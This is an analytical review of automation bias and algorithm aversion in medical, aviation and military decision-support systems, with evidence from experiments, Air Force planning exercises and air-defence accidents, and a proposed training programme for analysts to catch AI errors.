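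The difference makes sense if people lose the skills they leave to the machine. A pilot who supervises an autopilot still reads her instruments throughout the flight, but she doesn't need to work out her position because the map display always shows it. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their cognitive skills better if they stay engaged while the automation flies. A pilot might, for instance, estimate her position before looking at the map.

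But the experiment tested each pilot at only one point in their career, so it shows which skills were weak without showing whether they had declined. Some pilots may never have been good at navigating in their heads. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* links the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 to skills lost through automation, but the passage it quotes from the accident report cites "the absence of any training" in flying by hand at high altitude. Pilots who were never taught a skill cannot have lost it, and they need proper instruction before regular practice can maintain it.

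### Whether workers learned to catch the machine's errors

None of these studies shows whether people became better at recognizing when the machine was wrong. A detection rate is the share of patients in whom a doctor found something. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors who reached 39.5 per cent with the software could have checked its marks carefully or investigated every one. To measure calibrated reliance, researchers would have to record each mark the software made, whether it was right, and what the doctor did about it.

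Trusting the boxes too much has drawbacks that the detection rate doesn't measure. In the Austrian study, 71 of the 592 growths that doctors removed and sent to a laboratory were not polyps. Nobody recorded how many of those the software had marked, or whether doctors removed fewer of them as the year went on.

Like the doctor in de Véricourt and Gurkan's model, doctors get one-sided feedback, because the laboratory examines only the growths they remove. Years of use could therefore teach them a lot about the software's false alarms and very little about the growths it misses.

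The customer-support data also don't show why agents followed the assistant's suggestions more closely over time. The agents may have learned which suggestions were good, or they may have stopped reading them critically. To find out, someone would have to grade the suggestions, including the ones that agents rejected.

In experiments with planted errors, readers of medical images did much worse when the machine was wrong. Sánchez describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced readers rated 80 per cent correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82 and 46 per cent correctly. In another experiment, ten British screening readers detected a median of 71 per cent of a set of cancers on their own, but only 39 per cent with help from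 an AI that had missed all of them. Both experiments contained far more machine errors than real screening would.

The very experienced readers in the first experiment had years of practice with mammograms but not with this machine, so their better results do not show that using AI teaches people to catch its mistakes. A hospital could test whether it does by giving its doctors one set of recorded examinations before the software arrives and another a year later, both with some false marks and some polyps left unmarked. Doctors at a hospital without the software could take the same tests for comparison. Testing both groups on unmarked recordings as well would show whether doctors who got better at catching the software's errors had kept their ability to work without it.

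## Military evidence: experiments, exercises and accident reports

Armed forces can rarely study their decision-support systems the way hospitals have studied detection software, because combat conditions keep changing and much of the data is secret. Most public evidence about soldiers and machines comes from survey experiments, exercises that the armed forces run and report themselves, and investigations of disasters.

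### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 West Point cadets. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country study who were 25 or under and had attended university. In most rounds participants received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, and the experimenters randomized whether it was right.

| AI advice in the easier rounds | Cadets | Civilians |
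|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong recommendation | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch to a right recommendation | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone than civilians to automation bias and about equally prone to algorithm aversion. They count every failure to switch to a correct recommendation as algorithm aversion.

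Both pairs of percentages are easy to misread because the 516 and 1,592 rounds appear to include all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. Looking only at rounds with wrong advice, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate that cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent. The cadets still did much better, but they followed wrong advice about twice as often as the 3.9 per cent suggests.

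The figures for algorithm aversion are more misleading. If half of the 516 recommendations to cadets were right, the 229 cases of supposed aversion make up 89 per cent of the right ones. The cadets can hardly have distrusted the AI that much. The count probably includes every case in which a cadet's first answer was already right, with nothing to change, so the similar percentages for cadets and civilians do not show that the two groups were equally averse to good advice.

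The same assumption gives a rough estimate of how the advice affected people's scores. Cadets received about 258 right recommendations and corrected about 29 mistakes because of them, while wrong recommendations led them to make 20 new mistakes. Civilians corrected about 78 mistakes and made 143 new ones. So advice that was right only half the time left cadets' scores about the same and left civilians with around 65 fewer correct answers. Chance could shift the number of corrected mistakes by ten or twenty in either direction, or somewhat more, but not enough to eliminate the civilians' loss. This estimate is better evidence of calibrated reliance among cadets than their low error count, since someone who never changed an answer would also never follow wrong advice.

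The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the instructions said the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" as when they said it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was described as an AI or a human made little difference to them. Among the young civilians, neither the adviser's testing nor its being an AI or a human had a clear effect. The adviser described as well tested was wrong as often as the one still being tested, but participants could not know this. The cadets' response would help them when test reports are honest, but a supplier who exaggerates could mislead them.

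### Whether training explains the difference

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education, including West Point's teaching on AI, may explain why cadets did better, but say they cannot prove it. People were not randomly assigned to West Point, which selects its students, and only 236 of the 529 cadets invited chose to complete the survey, for a tiny bonus on their course mark. Men made up 72 per cent of the cadets and 43 per cent of the civilians, who came from nine countries.

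In the five practice rounds, which had no time limit, the cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52 per cent. With two possible answers, 52 per cent is hardly better than guessing. Some civilians may have misunderstood the task or clicked through it without much effort. People who are guessing have little reason to prefer their own answer to a machine's, so they may follow wrong advice more often without having a particular bias towards machines.

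After the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice are still only 0.39 times the civilians'. But five practice rounds measure skill poorly. Someone who would get 77 per cent right in the long run will often score three or five out of five by luck. At these averages, luck probably accounts for more than half of the variation in scores within each group, so adjusting for the scores removes only part of the effect of any real difference in skill.

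Timing is also a problem, because the civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after many people had seen chatbots give confident-sounding wrong answers. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. But they accept that the later date explains some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI.

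The model showed no relationship between people's knowledge and experience of AI and how often they followed wrong advice, which counts against the idea that AI education protected the cadets. It also showed no effect of trust in AI. West Point might still have taught its cadets something useful that these questions did not measure, such as the habit of checking a recommendation against the evidence. To find out, researchers would have to test cadets when they arrive and again after the relevant courses, preferably with some randomly assigned to take the courses later.

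The experiment also did not measure learning. The survey took about 12 minutes, and participants received feedback only in the practice rounds, where it covered their own answers but not the adviser's. Even participants who started out well calibrated therefore had no chance to show whether they could adjust to a particular machine, as people did in laboratory experiments where they saw outcomes immediately.

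### A little knowledge of AI

The nine-country study is the main reason to expect AI knowledge to matter. Horowitz and Kahn combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into an index from 0 to 1. They predicted that people who knew nothing about AI would avoid its advice, people who knew a little would overestimate their understanding and follow its advice too readily, and people who knew a lot would be more careful.

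Their statistical model fits this pattern. The chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent at the bottom of the index, peaked at 25 per cent and fell to 16 per cent at the top. These figures include switches to both right and wrong answers, so they are not rates of automation bias.

The fall at the high end of the index is less certain than it looks. Under the published coefficients, the curve reaches 16 per cent only at an index of 1, but nobody in the sample scored above 0.86. At 0.86 the model gives about 19 per cent, almost the same as for people with no AI background. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, so relatively few people determine the shape of the upper part. However, the simple averages also decline among people with more AI background, so the pattern is unlikely to come entirely from the choice of curve.

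Kahn and colleagues use this pattern to argue that cadets, with an average index of 0.41, have moved beyond the stage of overconfidence. They would be past it in the simple averages, where switching peaks at an index of around 0.2. But the fitted curve peaks at about 0.42, so by that measure the cadets should be switching most. The two studies also weighted the parts of the index differently, so the cadets' position on the curve is uncertain.

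The curve compares different people at one time, so it does not show what happens as one person learns more about AI. People who know a lot about AI may also be more careful or better at visual tasks. Skill and difficulty also affected whether people switched after AI advice. Each additional practice aircraft they identified correctly lowered the chance of switching by about one percentage point, and the harder rounds raised it by about three and a half points.

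### The Air Force's planning exercises

In 2025 the US Air Force began a series of exercises called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In each one, software teams have about two weeks to build tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation. The exercises involve professionals, and the problems are much harder than identifying an aircraft.

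In DASH 2, held in July 2025, the task was to choose the best available weapon system for each target. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software produced recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people working alone. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. In DASH 3, held in September 2025, the task was to make longer plans that could combine aircraft, refuelling, electronic warfare and cyber operations. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), an official account, reports that software made such plans up to 90 per cent faster than people did.

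| Exercise | People alone | Software | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Software "on par" with people; 70% valid for one tool |
| DASH 3 | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | 97% viable for the best tool; 48% for people |

The times for DASH 2 in the table come from Major General Robert Claude, who was part of the team that ran it. He was more cautious about quality than the official account. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he said that not all of the machine's plans would have worked, and that the errors were subtle. He told The War Zone, in *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, that the software might, for example, propose an infrared-guided weapon despite cloudy weather. Both accounts can be true, because the people's plans may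 have contained just as many errors. The official account does not give a figure for those errors.

The number of options is a poor measure of how much the software helps. Checking 6,000 solutions at ten seconds each would take one person more than 16 hours, and at 70 per cent validity about 1,800 of them would be wrong. But a planner needs only one good plan. If she checks plans one at a time, she will find a valid one after about 1.4 checks on average (1 ÷ 0.7). At five minutes per check, that would take about seven minutes, compared with 16 minutes by hand. This would be a useful saving, but far less than the 400-fold gain in speed that Breaking Defense calculated from Claude's figures.

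It also assumes that she notices when a plan is wrong. To reject the infrared weapon, she has to know how cloud affects it and remember to check the weather. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, says he wants to start with narrow uses because operators then have a good idea of what the results should look like and can second-guess the machine.

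In DASH 3, by contrast, the organizers deliberately gave participants unfamiliar problems, put them under time pressure and had them read about 20 pages of documents beforehand, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The developers of the software that scored 97 per cent had reorganized the briefing data into a form it could use. The simulation did not include weather, and people added its effects by hand.

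The 97 per cent therefore comes from the best of several tools, using well-prepared data, and the 48 per cent from people working outside their usual field. Neither account reports how the other tools scored. The result suggests that software can help most when people face too much new information, which is also when they are least able to check a plan. A crew that produces workable plans only half the time may still recognize a good one, since judging a plan is often easier than inventing one, but the published results do not show whether it can.

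According to Breaking Defense, the Air Force itself evaluated the plans. It is unclear from the accounts what counted as viable and tactically valid, how many plans there were, or whether the evaluators knew which ones came from software. Evaluators who knew might have judged the software's plans more strictly or more leniently. The comparison would be much more convincing if an independent panel had scored unlabelled plans.

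### What operators learned in the exercises

The Air Force has published little about whether operators learned from these exercises. During DASH 2, the 711th Human Performance Wing, an Air Force research unit, collected data on operators' performance, workload and teamwork. According to the official account, the findings confirmed that AI can speed up decisions. The account does not include how well operators planned without the software before and after the exercise, or how often they accepted invalid plans.

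Henley writes that trust in the software rose steadily during DASH 3. Most of the quoted evidence comes from one participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who was sceptical at first but came to see some outputs as "about 80% solutions". She describes using them as a starting point, which sounds like sensible reliance. But her trust could also have risen because the tool was fast and pleasant to use.

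In May 2026, in an exercise called MASH, the Air Force combined tools that worked out what could be done about a target, matched forces to it and built the full plan. The official account, *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* (Henley), reports a "remarkable increase" in the number and quality of plans in the second week. Developers sat behind the operators and kept changing the software in response to their comments, so the improvement may have come from better software, more practised operators or both. Keeping the software unchanged for some of the crews would have separated the two effects.

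Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and that with the tool it could complete five or six in the same time. He too had had another week of practice by then.

Linking several tools also creates more chances for errors to enter a plan. If each of the three steps were right 90 per cent of the time and no later step corrected an earlier mistake, only 73 per cent of plans would be right throughout (0.9³). An operator who saw only the final plan might not be able to tell where it had gone wrong. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), the exercise's director, Colonel John Ohlund, said that analysis was continuing and that early trends showed much faster decisions, but he gave no error rates.

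The Air Force announced in September 2026 that it had held another DASH round. A Space Force officer led a crew that worked with Air Force battle managers. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* mentions data on operators' workload but neither error rates nor any test of what operators had learned. A lower workload could mean that people have more time to check recommendations or that they have stopped checking them.

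### Targeting software in use

Militaries already use some decision-support systems in war. The US Maven Smart System combines data from many sensors and uses image recognition to help staff find and identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that the 18th Airborne Corps, a US Army formation, used it with 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. They also write that it cut targeting time by a factor of 100, but this may be the same saving described in another way, since 2,000 is 100 times 20.

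US Central Command reportedly used Maven extensively in the 2026 war against Iran. Citing a March 2026 Bloomberg report, Kahn and colleagues write that Maven brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time.

These figures measure the speed of the whole process, but not how long an operator spends checking each target, how often she rejects one, or what she learned in training about the system's mistakes. A faster process could leave more time for checking if software takes over collecting and sorting data, or less if commanders use the time saved to attack more targets.

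Accounts of Israel's Lavender system, which has produced lists of suspected combatants in Gaza, differ on where the problem lay. Early reports said that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably incorrect. Citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, they attribute the system's use to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If the early reports are right, operators had too little time to check targets properly, but if commanders set a low threshold, operators could have followed the rules carefully and still approved many wrong targets.

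### Two disasters and two opposite errors

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses US Army and Navy air defence incidents as a case study of how people fail with automated systems. The two best-known incidents involve opposite errors.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed its two crew members. The Patriot software had misclassified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid, in organizations that usually left the system on its automatic settings.

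The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad. The aircraft's identification signal had probably failed, and the battery lacked communications that would have given it a fuller picture of the airspace. The crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

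The crew followed a wrong recommendation, which fits the definition of automation bias. But they also did what the Army had trained them to do, in what they believed was self-defence. Kahn and colleagues attribute the mistake to the organization rather than to the individual operator's judgement when the organization's procedures require people to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. A crew of very well-calibrated people from the West Point experiment might also have fired under the same procedures and with the same minute available.

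USS Vincennes, a US Navy cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used. The crew had about seven minutes between the airliner's take-off and the moment they launched the missiles. Some of them believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving towards the ship.

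The ship's combat system, Aegis, had recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian identification code. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. The investigation suggested that stress, fixation on the expected attack and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major part. The report of a military code probably arose because an operator's equipment was still set to the area around the airport, where it could pick up a military aircraft on the ground.

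Kahn and colleagues present this as an example of the harm algorithm aversion can do, because the crew rejected a correct output from the machine. The investigation supports a slightly different description, in which the crew misread or misreported the machine's data rather than considering a recommendation and rejecting it. They did so in part because the display showed altitude as a number without directly indicating whether it was rising or falling, so someone had to compare successive readings in the middle of a battle. More trust in Aegis would not have helped a person who believed it was showing a descending aircraft.

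The War Zone describes a clearer example of aversion from US trials of AI assistants in fighter cockpits several years ago. One pilot switched his assistant off before it could support the flight because he was convinced it would endanger him.

The Patriot crew needed a reason to doubt one particular kind of classification, while the Vincennes crew needed to see a simple fact that was already in their system. Someone who studied only one of these cases might conclude that crews should overrule their machines more often (Patriot) or rely more on their instruments (Vincennes), but neither rule would have prevented both disasters.

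John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot for decades. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argued that automation had changed the operators' job from controlling the system to supervising it, but that the Army had not given them the expertise to supervise it well. Crews trained largely through routine drills, which made them quick at following procedures but did little to prepare them for times when the system was wrong. Bainbridge had described the same problem in industrial plants twenty years before the Patriot losses, though Patriot crews had much less time to recover.

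Hawley and his colleagues also found that pre-war tests had shown the system sometimes misclassified aircraft. The Army had neither adequately corrected the fault nor covered it in crew training. Crews could hardly have discovered such a rare fault in their own practice, so they depended on the testers to tell them about it.

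## Training programmes: what has been tested and what follows

Patriot crews had not practised with the kind of misclassification that led them to fire on friendly aircraft. An obvious remedy is to let operators practise with a machine that fails. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology have tested this with a simulated spacecraft life-support system, which runs by itself until a fault occurs, such as a leaking valve. An automated aid then raises an alarm and displays a diagnosis. The operator can check the diagnosis against gauges and graphs. Each reading appears only when she clicks on it, so the researchers know which ones she looked at.

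### Practising with a machine that fails

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* compared two ways of preparing 23 engineering students for failures of a diagnostic aid. All the students heard that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For about half, the aid also raised no alarm for two of the ten training faults, and the experimenter told them which faults they had detected. All the students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes.

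When the aid first missed a fault in this period, 80 per cent of the students who had only heard the warning failed to notice in time, compared with 18 per cent of those who had practised with missed alarms. Each group had only about ten students, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but chance would rarely produce such a large difference.

The practice did not protect them against wrong diagnoses. For the last fault, the aid raised an alarm but displayed a wrong diagnosis, and 74 per cent of the students accepted it, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment from the same laboratory in which students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely while the aid was silent. An operator who has to guard against both omission and commission errors therefore needs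 practice with both kinds of failure.

Students learned much the same lesson when the aid missed a fault during the work itself. When it missed another a little later, 22 per cent of the students who had only heard the warning overlooked the fault, close to the 18 per cent in the other group. The advantage of including failures in training is that people experience their first one where it does no harm.

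Seeing an automated aid fail once can make people less likely to accept its later mistakes. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested 88 students who had already shown that they could find faults without the aid. Half of them received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session and could see the mistake at once, because a wrong repair left the alarm on. The aid was then right either five or 20 times in a row before it gave every student a wrong diagnosis. Nine of the 44 students with no earlier failure accepted this diagnosis (20 per cent), compared with two of the 44 who had seen one (5 per cent). The longest sessions had only about two hours of work with the aid, so nobody knows whether the effect would last for weeks.

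Six of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had not looked at all the readings they needed. The other five had looked at all of them, but most seem to have taken in little of what they saw. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Training that only makes people open more readings would not help those five.

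In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency, or checking a machine too little, arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention. They found that it affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias.

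The Berlin experiments support much of this. Warnings alone left many students unprepared, and some still made mistakes after practising with failures. But errors fell from nine to two among groups of 44, a substantial drop, which suggests that training can reduce automation bias even if, as the review claims, it cannot prevent it. Practice with a machine that is always right is also very different from practice with one that fails. The main uncertainty is whether professionals would benefit too, since the participants were students new to the task.

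### Teaching people where the machine fails

Seeing a few failures may make people more careful in general, but calibrated reliance also requires knowing which cases need extra care. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) proposes teaching this through selected examples. The trainee makes her own prediction on a real case, then sees similar cases and the features they share, and works out for herself why the AI does well or badly on them. The researchers used a simulated AI with known weak areas so they could check whether trainees had learned the right lesson.

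*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) tests a related method, in which an algorithm finds groups of cases that call for more or less reliance on the AI and describes them in words. On a task with driving images, people and the AI working separately were each right about 79 per cent of the time, but people who used the AI without learning about these groups scored 77 per cent. Accuracy rose after people had learned about the groups. A simpler introduction that left them out produced no significant improvement, which suggests that familiarity with the task does not fully explain the gain. This is weaker evidence that the simpler introduction was less effective, because its effect could have narrowly missed statistical significance and still been almost as large.

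The method had no effect on accuracy in a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The AI scored about 20 percentage points higher than people did on their own. People using the AI scored about 75 per cent with or without the training, slightly more than the AI alone. The researchers think this gap and the AI's explanations left little for the training to add. When a machine is much better than its user, accepting nearly all its answers is already a good policy. Training about its weak areas should help most when the two are closer in ability and make different mistakes.

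This kind of teaching could also mislead people. The 2021 paper warns that someone who fabricated the AI's predictions during training could teach workers to rely on it whenever that person wanted. A supplier might achieve the same effect just by leaving out cases the AI handled badly, so it would be safer for independent testers to choose the examples.

### Training a crew to coordinate

A crew also has to keep sharing information when something fails. Johnson, Demir and colleagues studied this in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (2021), with 30 teams that flew a simulated drone to photograph targets. In each team, one participant planned the route and another took the photographs. The pilot was a researcher in another room who followed a script, but the participants believed it was a computer program.

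Ten teams received ordinary training. Another ten received coordination training, in which the pilot set an example by passing on or requesting important information after 20 seconds instead of 60. The last ten received what the researchers called calibration training. They learned that the pilot was still in development and made mistakes, saw it respond late in a practice mission, and were told to keep trying.

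Over five 40-minute missions, the researchers introduced two main kinds of problem. Sometimes the pilot failed, for instance by misunderstanding a message or flying towards an enemy position after a simulated cyberattack. Sometimes equipment failed, as when the photographer's flight data disappeared. They expected calibration training to help with the pilot's failures and coordination training to help with the equipment failures.

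Coordination training instead helped teams overcome the pilot's failures, but made no detectable difference to how well they overcame equipment failures. Compared with teams given ordinary training, these teams also volunteered more information relative to what they requested and dealt with targets faster. Calibration training did not significantly improve performance on any of these measures. After the last mission, however, teams that had received it agreed more strongly than the others that they trusted the pilot. A longer trust questionnaire showed no such difference.

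The benefit of coordination training needs confirmation because it appeared on a different kind of failure from the one the researchers predicted. The evidence on speed is also weaker than it looks, because the analysis treated more than 900 results from individual targets as largely independent, although they came from only 30 teams. The experiment took place in one seven-hour session, so it does not show how long the habit lasts.

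Better expectations failed to improve performance in this task, which is not surprising. Only the pilot could steer the drone, so the participants had to get the right information through to it and could not take over themselves. Knowing when the software is likely to be wrong is more useful to an analyst who can reject its recommendations.

### What the rules require

Under the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a legally non-binding document that the United States launched in 2023, states should train the people who use or approve military AI. The training should help them understand what a system can and cannot do, and reduce the risk of automation bias. The January 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, requires the armed services to set up training and review it periodically,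 so that operators and commanders understand what a system can and cannot do in realistic conditions.

Neither document sets a minimum score for operators in catching the machine's errors. An armed force could therefore give a good lecture on a system's limitations and claim to have met much of the requirement. The Berlin experiments are a reason to want more than a lecture, because many participants missed the aid's failures even though they knew it could fail.

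Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, propose a stricter model from military aviation. They argue that forces should continuously train and evaluate people who work with AI, as they already do with aircrew. (Christianson and Herdt are US military officers.) They also want operators to learn about their own tendencies, which they say helps people correct themselves. Drivers with anti-lock brakes, for example, drove faster and closer to the car in front. The article does not test this training, and the review by Parasuraman and Manzey gives reason to doubt that awareness is enough.

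### A programme for aircraft analysts

The evidence is enough to design a reasonable training programme for analysts who use the aircraft-identification software, although none of these trials tested all the programme's parts together.

**Unaided baseline.** Before she sees the software, each analyst identifies 400 aircraft alone, which takes about 67 minutes at ten seconds each. If her long-run score is 76 per cent, her result will usually fall within about four points of that, compared with eight points for a test of 100 aircraft. The test provides a starting point for measuring any later loss of skill. No trial shows that taking it improves later performance.

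**Judgement before advice.** During training, the analyst records her own answer before the software displays its recommendation. This lets the trainer distinguish a mistake she would have made anyway from one the software caused. It seems less likely to teach her to recognize aircraft, since people in Gajos and Mamykina's nutrition experiment learned nothing when they decided first. She should therefore find out straight away which answer was right and which feature identified the aircraft. Whether she should keep answering first on duty depends on how much time she has.

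**Planted failures with immediate answers.** The Berlin experiments directly support this step, though they used students and a different task. The analyst should see wrong labels and, if the software also scans a stream of images, hostile aircraft that it failed to flag. The trainer should take these cases from records of the software's real errors and include some that look easy to a person, because people least expect software to fail on cases they find easy themselves. The analyst tries to say what the failures have in common before hearing the explanation.

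If the software is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, 300 ordinary images would contain only about six errors. A training set of 300 with 60 errors gives the trainee enough examples to find a pattern. The trainer must tell her that errors are ten times as common as in real use, or she may learn the wrong overall rate. A final session should return to the real rate without telling her when an error will come. The case for this session is based on inference, since people may catch errors they expect but miss the same errors when they are rare.

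**Two separate scores.** The trainer records how often the analyst accepts wrong advice and how often she rejects right advice. These can be combined to estimate how the team would do in service:

team accuracy = a × (1 − r) + (1 − a) × c

Here a is the software's accuracy in service, r is the share of right recommendations she rejects, and c is the share of wrong ones she overrules. For a choice between two answers, a trainer can use this formula and the results of a test with many planted errors to predict her performance when errors are rarer, provided she behaves the same way in both settings. The final session helps to check whether she does. With 60 wrong recommendations, the estimate of c is accurate only to within about 12 percentage points, so a trainer should not rank analysts on small differences.

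**Practice at operational tempo.** The analyst begins without a time limit, then works with ten seconds per image and finally with seven, while also answering radio messages. The messages are included because Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency arises when tasks compete for attention. Starting slowly is an inference, based on her need to learn what to check before she can learn to check it quickly.

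Analysts who work in a crew should practise together at this stage. An instructor can join the crew and pass on important facts before anyone asks, as the pilot did in Johnson and colleagues' coordination training. On a ship, for example, the instructor might announce that an approaching aircraft is climbing. Nobody has shown that people would keep a habit learned this way under the stress of combat.

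**Periodic unaided tests.** Every three months, each analyst identifies 100 new aircraft with the software off. That is too few to detect a small decline in one person, but 20 analysts together provide 2,000 answers, enough to measure their average to within about two points. The images must be as difficult as those in earlier tests, and analysts who do not use the software should take the same tests for comparison. If the airline pilots' results apply here, the test should concentrate on whatever analysts now leave to the machine. The three-month interval is a guess and should be revised using the first year's results.

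To retrain an analyst after a software update, the unit runs the old and new versions on the same 1,000 recorded images. Suppose the old version got 100 wrong and the new one gets 60 wrong, including 15 that the old version got right. The analyst should spend most of her practice on those 15, because experience has taught her to trust the software on them. She also needs to see some of the images that only the new version gets right, or she will keep overruling it on them.

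This step is also based on inference, but accidents show the danger of leaving it out. Christianson and colleagues describe how Boeing added flight-control software to the 737 Max so that it would fly like an older model, which avoided extensive pilot retraining. Two aircraft crashed after an erroneous sensor reading made the software push them into repeated dives. Retraining would not have fixed the design flaw, but it would have made pilots more likely to recognize what was happening.

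An armed force could test the whole programme by randomly choosing half of its analysts to start three months after the others. If both groups took the same tests at the beginning and again just before the second group started, comparing the groups' results would show what the programme had achieved.

### When training makes people too suspicious

Failures planted in training might teach analysts to distrust good advice. In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, trust fell sharply after the aid gave one wrong diagnosis. It recovered slowly as the aid gave correct ones, but never reached the level of the group that had not seen a failure.

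This could easily cancel the benefit. In the original example, the software is right on 90 of 100 aircraft. Suppose two courses each teach the analyst to catch seven of its ten errors instead of four.

| | Wrong recommendations overruled (of 10) | Right recommendations overruled (of 90) | Team score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4 | 5 | 89 |
| After a course on where the software fails | 7 | 5 | 92 |
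| After a course that makes her generally suspicious | 7 | 15 | 82 |

A trainer who counted only the errors caught would consider both courses equally successful. This is the main reason to keep two scores, and to teach where the software is reliable as well as where it is not.

Some evidence suggests that early failures need not have this effect. Students who had seen an early failure looked at 97 per cent of the readings needed to check a correct diagnosis, compared with 92 per cent for those who had not, and did not take significantly longer to decide. Their lower trust seems to have made them check more carefully, although these measures do not show how often they rejected a correct diagnosis. In Johnson and colleagues' experiment, teams that knew about the pilot's weaknesses in advance kept their trust in it after it failed. Telling people about a system's weaknesses and then letting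 them see it fail may therefore limit the loss of trust, but neither experiment compared this combination with failures without an explanation.

### Whether the time is well spent

Practice also takes operators away from other work. In the programme above, the baseline test takes a little over an hour, the planted failures about 100 minutes if each image and its answer take 20 seconds, and the final session 50 minutes. The total is less than four hours per analyst, plus 17 minutes for each periodic test. More effort goes into preparing the images, practising with a whole crew, and repeating part of the course after every update. Forces that already run simulators could reduce some of this effort. Johnson and colleagues needed only minor changes to their ordinary training for both of their alternatives.

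Training analysts to catch the software's errors is worth less when the software makes fewer of them. Catching 70 per cent of errors instead of 40 per cent corrects three more labels per 100 aircraft if the software is wrong ten times in 100, but only 0.3 more if it is wrong once in 100. With very accurate software, the course should therefore spend more time teaching analysts not to overrule it needlessly, unless the remaining errors are the most serious ones. For example, if an analyst learns to recognize the one situation in which the software labels an airliner hostile, catching that error once may justify the whole course.

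### When to change the system instead

At ten seconds per image, an analyst can check 360 images an hour. Training cannot give her more time, but it can help her choose which images to check. Suppose again that the software displays low confidence on a fifth of its images, and that these contain four-fifths of its errors. At 720 images an hour, she can check all 144 low-confidence images and have time left over. At 1,800 an hour, the low-confidence images take up all her time. If the software is wrong on one image in ten, it then makes 180 errors an hour, 36 of them on images she never checks. Above that speed, even a perfectly trained analyst cannot check all the low-confidence images, and the unit needs more people, fewer images or software that makes fewer errors.

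The design of the advice also matters. Manzey and colleagues cite an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice on their aircraft. One aid showed where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. Both aids helped when they were right. When they were wrong, pilots performed worse than with no aid, especially if the aid recommended an action. Rovira and colleagues found a similar pattern in command-and-control decisions.

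However, leaving more of the work to people does not always make them check more. In an experiment with 56 students, Manzey and colleagues compared three versions of the life-support aid. One displayed only a diagnosis, another added a list of actions, and the third carried out the actions once the student agreed. Students checked all three too little, possibly because all three offered the same ready-made diagnosis, which was the part that needed checking. But only students who had used the most automated version had trouble when they had to work without it.

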